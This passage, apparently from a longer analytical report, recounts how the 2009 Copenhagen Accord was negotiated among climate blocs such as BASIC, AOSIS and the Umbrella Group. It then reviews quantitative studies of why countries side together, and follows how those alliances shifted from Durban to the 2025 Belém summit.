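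A smaller meeting was the obvious way to break the deadlock. The EU, Japan, Canada and Australia wanted one, as did the Marshall Islands and Guyana. AOSIS and the LDC Group supported one for the Kyoto talks. Sudan, Bolivia and Venezuela resisted the idea or set conditions. On this question, the countries most exposed to climate change were closer to the rich countries than to much of the G77.

The largest concession of the summit also came on Thursday, when Hillary Clinton, the US secretary of state, announced that the United States would help to raise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020. She also criticised China for refusing outside checks. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 17 December 2009* (2009) mentions reports that China was softening its position on checks. China's deputy foreign minister, He Yafei, said that day that his government could discuss them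 as long as they respected its sovereignty.

### Who sat in the small group

The leaders began meeting in a side room on Thursday night. The UN secretariat kept no official list of participants, but Rajamani (2010), an Indian legal scholar, gives one. It includes all four BASIC countries, the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, Norway and Russia. Grenada spoke for AOSIS, Lesotho for the LDC Group and Sweden for the EU, and Sudan attended as chair of the G77. The Maldives, the Bahamas, Papua New Guinea, Ethiopia, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and several others also attended. Ramesh's statement to India's parliament, which The Hindu published, also names Bangladesh, Britain, France, Germany and Spain.

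ALBA, the left-wing Latin American alliance, had no seat. Rajamani presumes that the Danes left it out because its demands would have made a deal impossible, and calls the decision a "calculated but misjudged risk".

Rapp, Schwägerl and Traufetter reconstructed an hour and a half of Friday afternoon's meeting for *Der Spiegel* from accidentally recorded audio files. The draft agreement proposed halving global emissions from their 1990 level by 2050, but left two blanks, X and Y, for the cuts that industrialised and emerging countries would make. Angela Merkel, by now Germany's chancellor, wanted to fill them in. He Yafei said of the 50% goal, "We cannot accept it." Nicolas Sarkozy, the French president, accused China of hypocrisy, and He Yafei replied that developed countries had produced more than 80% of emissions in the past 200 years.

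The Chinese premier, Wen Jiabao, stayed away from the meeting, so He Yafei attended in his place. Rapp and colleagues report that Wen had heard at a royal dinner on Thursday that the Americans were arranging an important meeting without inviting him personally. Other leaders saw his absence as a snub, and it slowed the talks because He Yafei kept leaving to consult him. On Friday afternoon He Yafei asked for another pause. Rasmussen allowed 40 minutes, but the meeting never resumed.

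### The bargain between the United States and BASIC

At about six that evening the four BASIC leaders met in another room. Ramesh, who was there, describes the meeting in *Hard Choices at Copenhagen*, a 2014 article in The Hindu. The leaders agreed at once that BASIC must not take the blame for a collapse. About 15 minutes later President Barack Obama walked in unannounced and named three obstacles: a global emissions goal for 2050, outside checks, and a legally binding treaty.

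Obama gave way on the global goal almost immediately. Ramesh argued that such a goal could limit developing countries' room to grow, and that the 2°C limit, which the major economies had already recognised in July, was enough. But Obama refused to leave without a settlement on checks, and the negotiators went to a corner of the room to work out the wording.

Ramesh offered "international discussion" and then "international consultations". The Americans rejected both and wanted "assessment". He suggested "analysis", which his Brazilian colleague narrowed to "technical analysis". Obama thought consultations would produce only talk, until Ramesh told him that the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization already consulted their members in this way. They settled on "international consultations and analysis". The Americans got "technical" removed, and BASIC got a promise to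 respect national sovereignty.

China's chief negotiator, Xie Zhenhua, was so angry about this compromise that he banged the table and shouted. Wen quietly told the interpreter not to translate. The group, which included no European leader, then turned to the binding treaty. India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, said it needed much more work, and Obama agreed.

### What the Accord contained

The resulting three-page Copenhagen Accord recognised the scientific view that warming should stay below 2°C. By 31 January 2010, rich countries would submit targets for 2020 and developing countries would list actions. Each government chose its own figures. The least developed countries and small islands could act voluntarily, with outside support.

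Rich countries promised close to $30 billion for 2010 to 2012 and set a goal of raising $100 billion a year by 2020 from public and private sources. Developing countries would check their own actions and report on them every two years, and other governments could then ask for consultations and analysis. Actions that foreign donors paid for would face full international checks.

Much had disappeared from the drafts along the way.

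| Subject | In earlier drafts | In the Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Global emissions in 2050 | 50% below 1990 | "Deep cuts", no figure |
| Rich countries' emissions in 2050 | 80% lower | Nothing |
| Year in which global emissions peak | 2020 | "As soon as possible", and later for developing countries |
| Next step | A legally binding instrument within a year | Nothing |
| 1.5°C limit | AOSIS's main demand | A possibility to consider in a review by 2015 |

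The binding instrument was the last item dropped from the text. C2ES's *15th Session of the Conference of the Parties*, a summary by an American think tank, reports that it was still in the draft circulating when Obama announced the deal to the press, but was missing from the version that reached the plenary. The United States and other countries asked to restore it, but India, Saudi Arabia and others refused.

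### The overnight plenary

Rasmussen presented the Accord to the full conference at 3 a.m. on Saturday and gave delegates an hour to read it. Many had already learned of it from the news. When he tried to leave without hearing objections, Venezuela's delegate, Claudia Salerno, banged her country's nameplate on the table until her hand bled.

Tuvalu spoke first and said it could not accept the Accord. Its negotiator, Fry, compared the money on offer to "30 pieces of silver". Venezuela, Bolivia, Cuba and Nicaragua attacked the way a small group had written the text. Sudan likened the Accord's effect on Africa to the Holocaust, and several governments demanded that Sudan withdraw the remark.

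All the developed countries and most developing ones wanted to adopt the Accord, as did the spokespeople for AOSIS, the LDC Group and the African countries. The Maldives, which had wanted a 1.5°C limit as much as Tuvalu had, begged other developing countries not to abandon the document. Grenada, speaking for AOSIS, defended the process as "sincere and legitimate". The blocs at the centre of the dispute had therefore reached a deal of sorts, and the countries that stopped it mostly belonged to an alliance that had no seat in the small-group talks.

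Rasmussen concluded that he could not adopt the text without consensus. After more than two hours of huddles on the floor, the conference agreed at about 10.35 a.m. to "take note" of the Accord and let governments sign up individually. About 140 countries supported it within a year. The American delegate put the number of opponents at five or six. A year later, the Mexican president of the Cancún conference overruled Bolivia, the only objector there, but Rasmussen faced several objectors and had little authority left.

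### Where agreement was possible

The blocs agreed most easily on money. Ethiopia's prime minister, Meles Zenawi, had asked on behalf of the African countries for $10 billion a year from 2010 to 2012 and $100 billion a year by 2020. The Accord contains the same totals but is vaguer about who will pay. C2ES notes that small islands and African countries did not want to lose Clinton's offer, and Down To Earth reports that American and British delegates warned countries they would get nothing if they rejected the Accord.

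In the simple model of a joint emissions cut, countries exposed to climate damage pay reluctant ones to do more. At Copenhagen, rich countries instead offered money to exposed ones, which then backed a text far weaker than they had asked for. Norway objected to the word "bribe", since developing countries had requested the finance. Even so, a poor island state could sensibly accept a bad deal that included money for sea walls.

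Careful wording was enough to settle the disputes over the temperature goal and over checks on countries' climate actions, though both had looked harder to resolve. A review clause mentioned 1.5°C without promising it, and the phrase "consultations and analysis" was vague enough for both sides to claim success. Obama's adviser David Axelrod said the United States could now review what China was doing, while Ramesh told India's parliament that the guidelines for the consultations would protect national sovereignty.

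The Umbrella Group wanted binding targets for all major economies, but BASIC would accept none for its members. India had ruled them out in parliament on 24 November, according to India Environment Portal's *Calling attention to the Government's changing position on climate change* (2009). Vaguer wording could not settle the dispute, because a target either binds China and India or it doesn't. It could not settle the dispute over a number for global emissions in 2050 either. Under the consensus rule, only terms that the least willing party accepted could pass, and these turned out to be voluntary pledges.

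Dannecker and colleagues note that the EU, the LDCs and Latin American countries such as Colombia, Costa Rica and Chile all favoured an ambitious, binding agreement. Britain's lead negotiator, Pete Betts, began to bring such countries together after Obama left the leaders' room for the BASIC meeting. They could have signed a treaty with one another, but it would have left out the largest emitters.

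### How much do costs explain?

Costs best explain the fight over numbers, including its oddest episode. In *Copenhague : la faute de la Chine*, Lynas (2009), who attended as climate adviser to the Maldives, accused China of wrecking the summit. In his full account, which the Taipei Times (2009) reprinted, the Chinese delegate insisted on deleting the rich countries' promise to cut their own emissions by 80%, and Merkel asked why those countries could not even mention their own targets.

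The blocs may have deadlocked because halving global emissions would have required developing countries to limit their own, even if rich countries made deep cuts. In 1990, rich and developing countries each produced roughly half of the world's emissions, or 50 of every 100 tonnes. Halving the total would leave 50 tonnes. If rich countries cut their emissions by 80%, they would emit 10 tonnes, leaving 40 for developing countries, 20% less than they emitted in 1990. China's emissions were already far above their 1990 level. Even if rich countries emitted nothing, developing countries could emit only as much as in 1990. Merkel made much the same point in the recorded meeting.

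So once the rich countries' figure and the global one were both written down, anyone could work out the developing countries' share by subtraction. Martin Khor, who headed the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, published a reply to Lynas. Gang He's *Re* (2010), a mailing-list post that reproduces part of the reply, summarises it as arguing that 80% was unfairly low and that rich countries should cut by at least 200–400%. Rich countries could exceed 100% only by removing carbon from the air or paying for cuts elsewhere.

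Lynas puts most of the blame on China, but Ramesh proudly told parliament that the global target for 2050 had disappeared because of developing countries, "particularly India". He said the target would have turned into a binding commitment for them. Although the two witnesses were opposed, both accounts and a recording indicate that BASIC's largest members removed the target.

Cost explains less about the 2020 targets. China had already announced its intensity target, and some estimates put the cost of meeting it close to zero. Wen told the summit that the target was voluntary and unconditional, and would stand whatever happened there (Li, 2009, *Wen stresses China's efforts in emission cuts*). Making it binding would have cost China little by 2020. An analyst whom Lynas quotes thought that China feared pressure for stricter limits a few years later, a future cost that nobody could measure.

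Costs and exposure can't explain some of the positions countries took. Brazil, like China, expected its emissions to grow, yet by Lynas's account its representative called China's objection to the 80% figure illogical. Tuvalu, which may disappear under the sea, and Venezuela, which depends on oil, both rejected the Accord because a small group had written it. Tuvalu also thought it was far too weak.

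### Did Denmark lose the deal?

Khor blamed the hosts for holding a secret meeting of selected countries, which in his view ruined any chance of success. Many of the delegates whom Dannecker and colleagues interviewed had similar complaints. Rasmussen had been prime minister for less than a year and had little experience of UN meetings. He skipped speakers he expected to disagree with him, ignored points of order and once called for a vote, which the rules did not allow. "Nobody trusted the Danes anymore," one delegate recalled. Most interviewees were anonymous and spoke more than a decade later, but the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported much of the same anger at the time.

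Mistrust best explains the second failure, and it also explains why the conference wasted most of Wednesday. The Accord might well have passed if the Danes had given ALBA a seat in the small room and given the plenary more than an hour to consider it.

The Kyoto group had made almost no progress on targets before Denmark circulated a draft, and BASIC had set its terms in Beijing nine days before the summit. The leaders who refused the numerical targets on Friday were in the room, so exclusion can't have been their reason. The Cancún summit is a rough test of how much better management could have changed. Mexico ran it well, and governments formally adopted most of what the Accord contained, but their emission pledges stayed voluntary.

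### The Senate and outside checks

Obama could not promise much. His government had conceded in November that Congress would pass no climate law before the summit, and the Senate could still block any treaty, as it had with Kyoto. He offered to cut emissions to 17% below their 2005 level by 2020. This was about 4% below the 1990 level, a smaller cut than the United States had accepted at Kyoto for 2012. BASIC was asking rich countries as a group to cut their emissions by 40%.

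These limits made both sides wait. The Senate would not accept binding targets unless China did too, and China would not accept them at all. In the recorded meeting, Obama told the other leaders that without "a sense of mutuality" they would struggle to make progress, and then proposed to settle the targets elsewhere. Dialogue Earth's *Recording reveals dramatic Copenhagen closing* concludes that the United States used the Chinese and Indian refusals as an opportunity to move towards the non-binding approach it preferred.

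The Senate's opposition is a plausible explanation, but in the final plenary the American delegation also argued for restoring the binding instrument. The Senate's opposition also does not explain why China rejected a 2050 goal that the United States, as a member of the Umbrella Group, had supported. In any case, the Senate's objections were partly about costs, as they had been in 1997.

American officials preferred to talk about outside checks. Science News' *Climate* reports that the United States and other delegations criticised China for refusing outside auditors. The refusal did hold up the deal, and Xie's outburst suggests that part of the Chinese delegation cared more about keeping auditors out than Wen did. In Chinese state media, Beijing Review (2010) wrote that Britain, Germany and Japan had made "unrealistic and unfair demands" because they did not understand developing countries,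 and China Daily's *Premier Wen at Copenhagen conference* (2009) credited Wen with saving the talks.

India also made concessions on checks, which it had probably resisted more over sovereignty than cost. Ramesh admitted in parliament that he had gone beyond the exchange of "information" he had promised. Checks were the one major dispute between the United States and BASIC that ended in a real compromise. After they settled it, nobody restored the emission targets.

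## Do shared costs really explain which countries side together?

Shared costs explain part of how countries divide in the climate talks, but the old split between industrialised and developing countries predicts what they say more reliably. Several researchers have tested this by comparing speeches and written submissions from many governments. They used income, emissions or the size of the fossil-fuel industry as stand-ins for the cost of cutting emissions, so a weak result for one of these doesn't prove that costs are unimportant.

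### Do members of a bloc talk about the same things?

Ministers give short speeches at each COP, usually after their blocs have met. In *Institutional Roots of International Alliances*, Genovese, McAlexander and Urpelainen analysed 959 of these speeches by 169 countries between 2010 and 2016. They expected members of a bloc to sound most alike when their economies were similar.

The speeches averaged 844 words and changed little from year to year, so the researchers combined each country's speeches into one text. A machine-learning program then turned each text into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects its words and their contexts. For every pair of countries, the researchers calculated the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, and it falls as they diverge.

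A simplified vector might contain only two numbers, counting how often a country mentions finance and floods. A country with (4, 3) and one with (8, 6) have a cosine of 1, because the second mentions both topics twice as often but in the same proportion. A country with (0, 5) mentions only floods. Its cosine with the first country is (4 × 0 + 3 × 5) ÷ (5 × 5), or 0.6.

This method is better at detecting shared topics than agreement. A donor that refuses to give more money and a poor country that demands it may both talk mainly about finance, and would then score as similar. Genovese and colleagues acknowledge the problem but argue that countries usually support action on the issues they emphasise.

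The table shows how much more alike two countries' speeches are when both belong to the same group. The results are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the scores vary across all pairs of countries. The last column also adjusts for differences in income, losses from extreme weather, UN voting, distance, military alliances and language.

| Both countries belong to | Blocs only | Allowing for Annex I status | Allowing for other differences too |
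|---|---|---|---|
| AOSIS | 0.27 | 0.28 | −0.02 |
| LDC Group | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Umbrella Group | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| BASIC | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Annex I | — | 0.63 | 0.31 |

BASIC has the strongest result of the four blocs, at 0.68 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, that would move a pair of countries from the middle of the ranking to the edge of the top quarter. From 2013 to 2016, all four members regularly called on developed countries to be more ambitious. But the estimate rests on only six pairs of countries, because the bloc has four members.

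The Umbrella Group's members sound alike mostly because they are industrialised countries. After controlling for Annex I status, the bloc's own effect is indistinguishable from zero except in the last column of results, where it is weakly significant. At the Durban summit in 2011, Canada and Australia made almost the same argument, both insisting on an agreement that covered all major emitters, but the position of Ukraine, another member, was not much like theirs.

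AOSIS has no measurable effect in the last column. Countries near each other tend to give similar speeches, which may explain some of the similarity among island states in the first two columns. The last column also covers only 139 countries, against 164 in the others, so some of the change may come from the missing countries. Singapore's speeches were less like those of Tuvalu and the Marshall Islands than those of an average pair. Singapore never used the word "vulnerable", while Tuvalu mentioned "vulnerability" 12 times.

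This doesn't contradict Betzold and colleagues, who found that AOSIS members agreed on the group's central demands. A minister who expects the AOSIS chair to demand a 1.5°C limit can use a short national speech to raise other issues.

Even the fullest model explains only about 8% of the variation in how similar two countries' speeches are. Most of that variation therefore has little to do with blocs or anything else the researchers measured.

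### What does shared exposure add?

Similar exposure made little difference to how similar two countries' speeches were. Among pairs of developing countries, when the gap in exposure was one standard deviation smaller, speeches were only about 0.04 standard deviations more alike. The evidence that exposure matters more for these pairs than for others is weak, significant only at the 10% level. The study found no such effect among pairs of rich countries.

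The measure may be part of the reason. It counts deaths and economic losses from events such as storms, floods and heatwaves, but not the slow sea-level rise that worries atoll states most. But Genovese and colleagues got similar results with a different index.

They also tested whether exposure mattered more within particular blocs. Exposure made no measurable difference in the LDC Group. Their main table of these results has no entry for AOSIS, the bloc where exposure should matter most, so the study is weak evidence against the exposure explanation for that bloc.

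### Is it income or the 1992 list?

Countries on the Annex I list might sound alike because they are rich, or because the list has given them the same role in the talks since 1992. The statistical evidence favours the second explanation, though not decisively. Pairs of Annex I countries still sounded more alike after the researchers accounted for the difference in their incomes, and that difference had no measurable effect of its own.

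Genovese and colleagues nevertheless conclude that economic similarity makes blocs coherent, because members sounded more alike in the groups they classed as economically homogeneous. Their classification is coarse. They count BASIC as homogeneous because all four members are developing countries with below-average incomes, even though Brazil was far richer than India. However, the blocs partly sort countries by income, which could hide income's effect in the model.

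Coordination within the European Union may also explain some of the similarity found for Annex I. More than half of the countries on the list were EU members, which agree on common positions before they negotiate, and the model doesn't account for EU membership separately.

The evidence from individual countries is also inconclusive. Israel and Saudi Arabia are rich but outside Annex I, and their speeches resembled those of some Annex I countries, as we would expect if income explained the similarities. But India is much poorer, and its speeches were as similar to those of Denmark and Switzerland as to those of Singapore and Namibia.

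The Annex I list also determines who pays, so countries outside it had a financial reason to defend it, as well as any loyalty they felt to other developing countries. Inherited membership and shared costs therefore partly overlap as explanations for which countries side together.

### What did countries demand before Copenhagen?

Written submissions contain more precise demands than speeches. Bailer and Weiler (2014), in *A political economy of positions in climate change negotiations*, had coders read 43 official documents, with more than 1,600 pages of proposed text, from the two years before the Copenhagen summit. The coders recorded how much each government thought rich countries should cut their combined emissions by 2020. They also scored each government's position on funding emissions cuts in developing countries, where 0 meant purely voluntary contributions and 100 meant compulsory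 payments of at least 2% of rich countries' GDP.

Annex I countries wanted an average cut of 31%, while developing countries wanted 42%. Russia asked for the least, 25%, and Bolivia for the most, 49%. The countries that would have to make the cuts wanted smaller ones, as we would expect if costs shaped their positions. But we would see the same pattern if developing countries simply held rich ones responsible for past emissions.

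To look for causes within each group, Bailer and Weiler measured how far each country was from the median position. They called countries near the median cooperative, because a compromise was most likely there. The median position on emissions cuts was 42.5%. Bolivia's position was 6.5 points higher and Russia's was 17.5 points lower. The measure counts both gaps as a lack of cooperation, so it can't separate Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's pushers from their draggers.

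Larger economies stood further from the median. With other factors held at their averages, the predicted distance on emissions cuts rose from 2.4 points for the smallest economy to 6.0 for the largest. The share of GDP from oil, gas and coal made no measurable difference on either issue. Membership of other international organisations, which might have encouraged countries to compromise, made no difference either.

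Each extra point on an exposure index brought a country's position on funding about 23% closer to the median, but had no clear effect on its position on emissions cuts. Bailer and Weiler suggest that exposed countries could compromise on funding because they needed a deal, but could not give way on cuts that might decide their survival. The measure could also hide an effect on cuts, since an exposed country that demanded very deep ones would count as uncooperative.

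Rich countries were further from the median than developing ones on emissions cuts, but closer to it on funding. Democracies were also closer to the median on funding, but not on cuts. The researchers think these governments offered money to compensate for their unwillingness to burden industry at home. A delegate from Botswana wanted compulsory payments, fearing that rich countries would withhold voluntary ones from countries that disagreed with them about targets.

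The coded positions seem reasonably accurate. The researchers also interviewed delegates from 56 countries, and the delegates' answers matched those positions closely on emissions cuts (a correlation of 0.92) and fairly well on funding (0.69).

### Why don't polluting industries always object?

The weak result for fossil fuels is surprising, because countries with large polluting industries should resist agreements if costs drive positions. Genovese (2019), in *Sectors, Pollution, and Trade*, suggests that emissions are a poor measure of cost unless one also knows how much an industry trades. An aluminium smelter that exports its metal can't easily raise its price if foreign rivals pay nothing for their emissions, but a power company whose customers have no other supplier can pass the cost on to them. Serbia's electricity industry, which pollutes heavily but exports little, supported international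 rules on emissions.

Genovese first examined 73 submissions that business associations sent to the climate talks between 2007 and 2014. Businesses rarely oppose climate agreements openly, so she treated vague language as a sign of reluctance. She used a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that often appear together, to separate general terms such as "carbon" and "mechanism" from more specific ones such as "market", "risk" and "cost". Associations from industries with both high emissions and a lot of trade used vaguer language, but emissions alone did not predict vagueness. All but five of the associations had their headquarters in OECD countries, so the result may not apply to industry in China or India.

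Government positions followed a similar pattern. The data cover 115 countries in 2001–2004, 2008–2011 or both. Coders read the reports that governments submitted to the UNFCCC, and Genovese combined the governments' positions on 43 issues into one scale of support for climate cooperation. She compared this scale with the emissions and trade of agriculture, mining and manufacturing. Emissions from these sectors predicted a government's position only in combination with trade.

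In manufacturing, the estimated effect of trade on support for cooperation is:

0.351 − 0.030 × G

Here G is manufacturing's share of the country's emissions, in per cent, and trade is on a logarithmic scale. The effect of trade is about +0.20 at a share of 5% and about −0.25 at 20%, so more trade goes with more support at the lower share and less support at the higher one. The effect changes sign at a share of about 12% for manufacturing, 19% for mining and 35% for agriculture. The pattern appeared for exports but not for imports.

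Denmark and Iceland illustrate the difference. Both export manufactured goods, but Denmark sells wind turbines and other advanced equipment, while Iceland sells aluminium and silicon, which take a lot of energy to make. Denmark scored about half a point higher on a scale from roughly −1.75 to 1.75.

More exposed countries also took more cooperative positions in this study. However, the coders rated governments as less cooperative if they wanted to keep the historical division of responsibility than if they wanted to change it. Governments that defended their exemption from binding targets, as the BASIC countries did, therefore scored lower by definition.

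Genovese's results, though not about blocs, help explain why crude measures of cost predict countries' positions so badly. Two countries with the same emissions may face very different political pressure, depending on whether their polluters compete abroad.

### Do countries join because they agree?

Agreement among the members of a climate bloc doesn't prove that the bloc caused it. If the members of BASIC take similar positions, they may have formed the bloc because they already agreed, or their meetings may have brought their positions together. A shared interest could also explain both the bloc and the agreement.

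Genovese and colleagues try to rule out other causes by controlling for income, voting at the UN and the other differences, but not for the cost of cutting emissions. If all four BASIC countries feared expensive caps on their emissions, that fear could have led them both to form the bloc and to give similar speeches. The researchers also merged seven years of speeches, so they could not compare a country's speeches before and after it joined a bloc.

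The way countries become members helps somewhat in separating membership from agreement. Governments drew up the Annex I list in 1992, so agreement in the 2010s can't have put a country on it. Membership of the LDC Group follows the UN's list, so a country doesn't qualify by agreeing with the others about climate. Poverty could still shape both membership and opinions. The members of BASIC and the Umbrella Group chose one another, so membership and agreement are much harder to separate in those groups.

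Bailer and Weiler did not try to measure the influence of blocs, and their data could not show it. When a government had made no submission of its own, they used its bloc's position, so members of the same bloc would appear to agree even if some had private doubts.

Common positions within a group may only show that countries join groups they already agree with. Castro (2020), in *National interests and coalition positions on climate change*, therefore looks instead for cases where a group fails to represent some of its members. She studied the Like-Minded Developing Countries, a bloc formed in 2012 that has included China, India, Saudi Arabia, Bolivia and Sudan. These countries differ greatly in the cost of cutting emissions and in their exposure to warming.

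She analyzed 222 submissions from the group and its members between 2013 and 2018. She split them into 50-word passages and used a topic model to sort the passages into 30 topics. She then compared how much the group and each member wrote about each topic, and read the submissions on adaptation and forests more closely.

The group took common positions on many of the main issues in the Paris negotiations, including finance, reporting and how to divide responsibility between rich and developing countries. The group and its members mostly divided the work on adaptation. Members disagreed about forests, and all 12 submissions on them came from individual countries. Bolivia proposed an alternative to carbon markets that would combine emissions cuts with adaptation. Malaysia gave this proposal only qualified support because it thought forest programmes should mainly cut emissions.

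China made 32 submissions of its own and India 27, while most of the group's weaker members made fewer than ten. Castro had expected weaker members to write more for themselves, because the group would represent powerful members best. Sri Lanka's submissions fell from 36 in the six years before 2013 to five in the next six, and Pakistan's fell from 21 to six. These countries may have been content to let the group speak for them. Castro still concludes that coalitions favour their strongest members, mainly because the group was quiet on several topics that mattered to weaker ones.

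Countries can take a common position without facing similar costs, as long as each has a reason to support it. An oil exporter may resist strict limits to protect its sales, while India may resist them to protect its growth. Japan and Russia also had different reasons for opposing limits on emissions trading.

### Could shared ideas of fairness explain the blocs?

Countries may also side together because they share a belief about who should act. Blaxekjær and Nielsen studied BASIC and five other groups that emerged between 2009 and 2012, using official statements, observations at three COPs and 15 interviews about one of the groups. BASIC and the Like-Minded Developing Countries defended the old division of responsibility, while the other four groups wanted developing countries to act too.

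The best evidence for this account is the contrast between BASIC and AILAC, a group of Latin American countries that includes Colombia, Costa Rica and Peru. Both groups consist entirely of developing countries, and Genovese and colleagues placed them in the same income category. Yet AILAC argued that developing countries should not use the old division of responsibility as an excuse for inaction. Its members' speeches were also the most alike of any group in that study, at 1.08 standard deviations after all the adjustments. Income and Annex I status can't explain why the two groups disagreed, but costs might, since most AILAC countries rely much less on coal than China, India or South Africa.

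AOSIS and the LDC Group also called for shared responsibility when they joined the EU in the Durban Alliance in 2011, in a joint statement asking every country to commit to "concrete efforts". This suited both groups' interests, because emissions from China harm an exposed country just as much as emissions from the United States do. South Africa took part in the alliance even though it belonged to BASIC, perhaps because it was hosting the summit and wanted it to succeed.

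Loyalty seems to matter as well. The Cartagena Dialogue, which began in 2010, brings together rich and developing countries that want faster progress. Its participants insist it is a forum for discussion, not a negotiating bloc. Blaxekjær and Nielsen report that many developing countries are reluctant to associate too closely with rich ones, partly out of loyalty to the G77. This reluctance can discourage formal alliances even between countries that want similar things.

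The study does not test whether these ideas of fairness explain which countries side together better than shared costs do. Most of the groups' arguments also suit their members' interests, as BASIC's defence of the old division does.

### How much do cost and exposure explain for each bloc?

Exposure to climate change explains a great deal about AOSIS's central demand, but much less about what its members say individually. The best evidence is the alliance's long record of demanding deep emissions cuts, not its members' speeches. Low costs probably helped the members agree.

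Poverty best explains why the LDC Group sides together. Its members talk about similar things, and they didn't choose one another. Exposure to climate change also contributes, mainly by strengthening their case for finance. The cost of cutting their own emissions explains very little.

Costs explain much of what the Umbrella Group originally wanted, especially for Japan and the other countries that hoped to buy emission allowances. Exposure to climate change explains almost nothing about the bloc. By the 2010s, its members sounded alike mainly because they were industrialised countries. They still had a cost reason to insist that all major emitters accept commitments, because otherwise their industries would compete with rivals that had no similar limits.

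BASIC is the hardest bloc to judge. Its members' speeches are very similar, but that could reflect expected costs, their shared exemption from binding targets or their regular meetings. The modelling from around 2010 supports a cost explanation for China and India. For Brazil and South Africa, the exemption and the influence they gained from membership are at least as plausible as explanations as costs are. Exposure to climate damage can't explain the bloc's resistance to binding limits.

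## What happened to the blocs when their members' interests diverged?

Few countries left their blocs when their interests diverged after 2009. Most joined a second or third group for the issues on which they disagreed with their original bloc, and kept working through that bloc on everything else.

### Durban, 2011: exposed countries side with the EU

At the Durban summit, the EU offered to take new Kyoto targets after 2012, which most developing countries wanted. In return, it asked for a timetable for a new treaty that would bind every country. AOSIS and the LDC Group wanted both, so they joined the EU in pressing the large emitters to agree. Their support made it hard for BASIC to describe the demand as one that rich countries were imposing on poor ones.

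The islands' exposure had not changed in the two years since Copenhagen, and the LDCs were no richer. But China's fossil carbon dioxide emissions had grown so fast that they were nearly as high per person as the EU's. A treaty that left China out would have protected the islands much less than it would have in the 1990s. The recession after 2008 had cut the EU's industrial output, which made its 2020 target easier and cheaper to meet. India's situation had changed little, and its emissions per person were about a fifth of the EU's.

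The members of BASIC responded differently. Brazil and South Africa signalled that they could accept a binding treaty, and China said it might do so after 2020 if certain conditions were met. India held out longest. Its environment minister, Jayanthi Natarajan, asked how she could sign away the livelihoods of 1.2 billion people without knowing what the treaty would contain. With the summit more than a day over schedule, she and Connie Hedegaard, by then the EU's climate commissioner, huddled on the conference floor and accepted a phrase suggested by a Brazilian negotiator, "an agreed outcome with legal force". Governments promised to finish the agreement by 2015 and apply it to all countries from 2020.

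### 2012: two new groups inside the G77

The Durban decision threatened developing countries' exemption from binding targets, much as the Danish draft had in 2009. Countries that valued the exemption organised to defend it as the Like-Minded Developing Countries (LMDC), which met in Beijing in October 2012. China and India joined, along with Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters, but Brazil and South Africa did not. Some members also belonged to the blocs that had just sided with the EU. Cuba was in AOSIS, for example, and Sudan was in the LDC Group.

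AILAC, the Latin American group that wanted developing countries to act too, appeared at the Doha summit that December. Panama was among its founders. Both new groups stayed inside the G77, where they argued opposite positions on who should cut emissions.

Hardly any country's abatement costs or exposure to climate change can have changed between the Durban and Doha conferences, but the new mandate had made existing differences matter more. While only Annex I countries faced binding targets, India, which burned coal, and Costa Rica, which ran largely on hydropower, could both defend developing countries' exemption without giving anything up. Once countries were negotiating a treaty that would apply to everyone, the exemption was worth much more to India than to Costa Rica.

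The Philippines may have changed blocs because its exposure to climate damage changed. It was an early member of the LMDC, but it left within about two years and later chaired the Climate Vulnerable Forum, a group of countries at high risk from warming. In between, in November 2013, Typhoon Haiyan killed more than 6,000 people there. The typhoon may have contributed to the move, though the country had suffered severe typhoons long before it joined the LMDC.

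### Paris, 2015: a coalition across the rich–poor line

Tony de Brum, the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, began holding private meetings of ministers from rich and poor countries in the months before the Paris summit. The ministers announced themselves as the High Ambition Coalition in the summit's second week. The coalition included the EU and many African, Caribbean and Pacific countries, and the United States joined a day later. Its members wanted a legally binding agreement with a strong long-term goal, recognition of the 1.5°C limit, common rules for tracking progress, and a review every five years.

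Brazil joined near the end, without the rest of BASIC. It had sharply reduced deforestation since 2004 and had already offered an absolute emissions cut, so it had less to fear from strict rules than India, which expected its coal use to keep growing. Solar and wind power had also become much cheaper, which lowered the cost of cutting emissions for most countries. Saudi Arabia's main cost was lost oil sales, which cheaper solar power did not reduce.

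The coalition was broad, but Paris succeeded partly because negotiators had stopped trying to agree on each country's share. At Warsaw in 2013, China and India objected to the word "commitments", and governments replaced it with "contributions". Each country would choose its own, and more than 180 had done so by the time the Paris summit opened.

In the model with one country of each type, a country that chooses its own cut stops at b/c, so the pusher would pledge 10%, the bystander 1.25%, the intermediate 1% and the dragger about 0.1%. The average is 3.1%, three times the uniform cut that could pass by consensus. But each country would make the same cut without a treaty, so the pledges alone add nothing. The model also treats all four countries as the same size, whereas AOSIS emits very little. To increase the cuts, the Paris Agreement requires a new and stronger pledge from each country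 every five years.

The US Senate remained an obstacle. On the last day, American lawyers noticed that the final draft used the word "shall" in the clause on rich countries' economy-wide targets, which could have made the Senate's consent necessary. An official read out a change to "should" as a technical correction, and the summit's French president declared the agreement adopted.

### Belém, 2025: from emissions to fuels

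Pledges settled how much each country would cut its emissions, but not what would happen to the countries that sell coal, oil and gas. In Dubai in 2023, governments agreed for the first time to "transition away from fossil fuels", but set no schedule. At the 2025 summit in Belém, Brazil, supporters asked for a roadmap for carrying out that promise.

*Reflections from COP30*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, counts 29 countries that signed a letter calling for a fossil fuel roadmap, and cites press reports that more than 80 supported the idea. At one point the draft decision offered three versions of the roadmap. According to *COP30 decisions*, a review by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, later drafts had none, and negotiators told one another that states such as Saudi Arabia and Russia would not accept one. The EU and its allies eventually accepted a text without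 it. C2ES reports that the summit's president, André Corrêa do Lago, then promised to work on roadmaps for fossil fuels and deforestation under his own responsibility, so that no government had to agree to them.

Russia is on the 1992 Annex I list and Saudi Arabia is not, so the list did not predict countries' positions in this dispute. Income from fuel exports predicted them much better, although Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's measure of abatement cost omits that income.

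Developing countries also won a goal of tripling the money for adaptation, which Carbon Brief's *COP30* (2025) lists among the summit's main results. Countries did not agree on who would pay or how to count the money. By the preparatory talks in June 2026, many diplomats complained that trust had weakened, and finance was again a major source of tension between rich and poor countries (Carbon Brief, *Bonn climate talks*, 2026).

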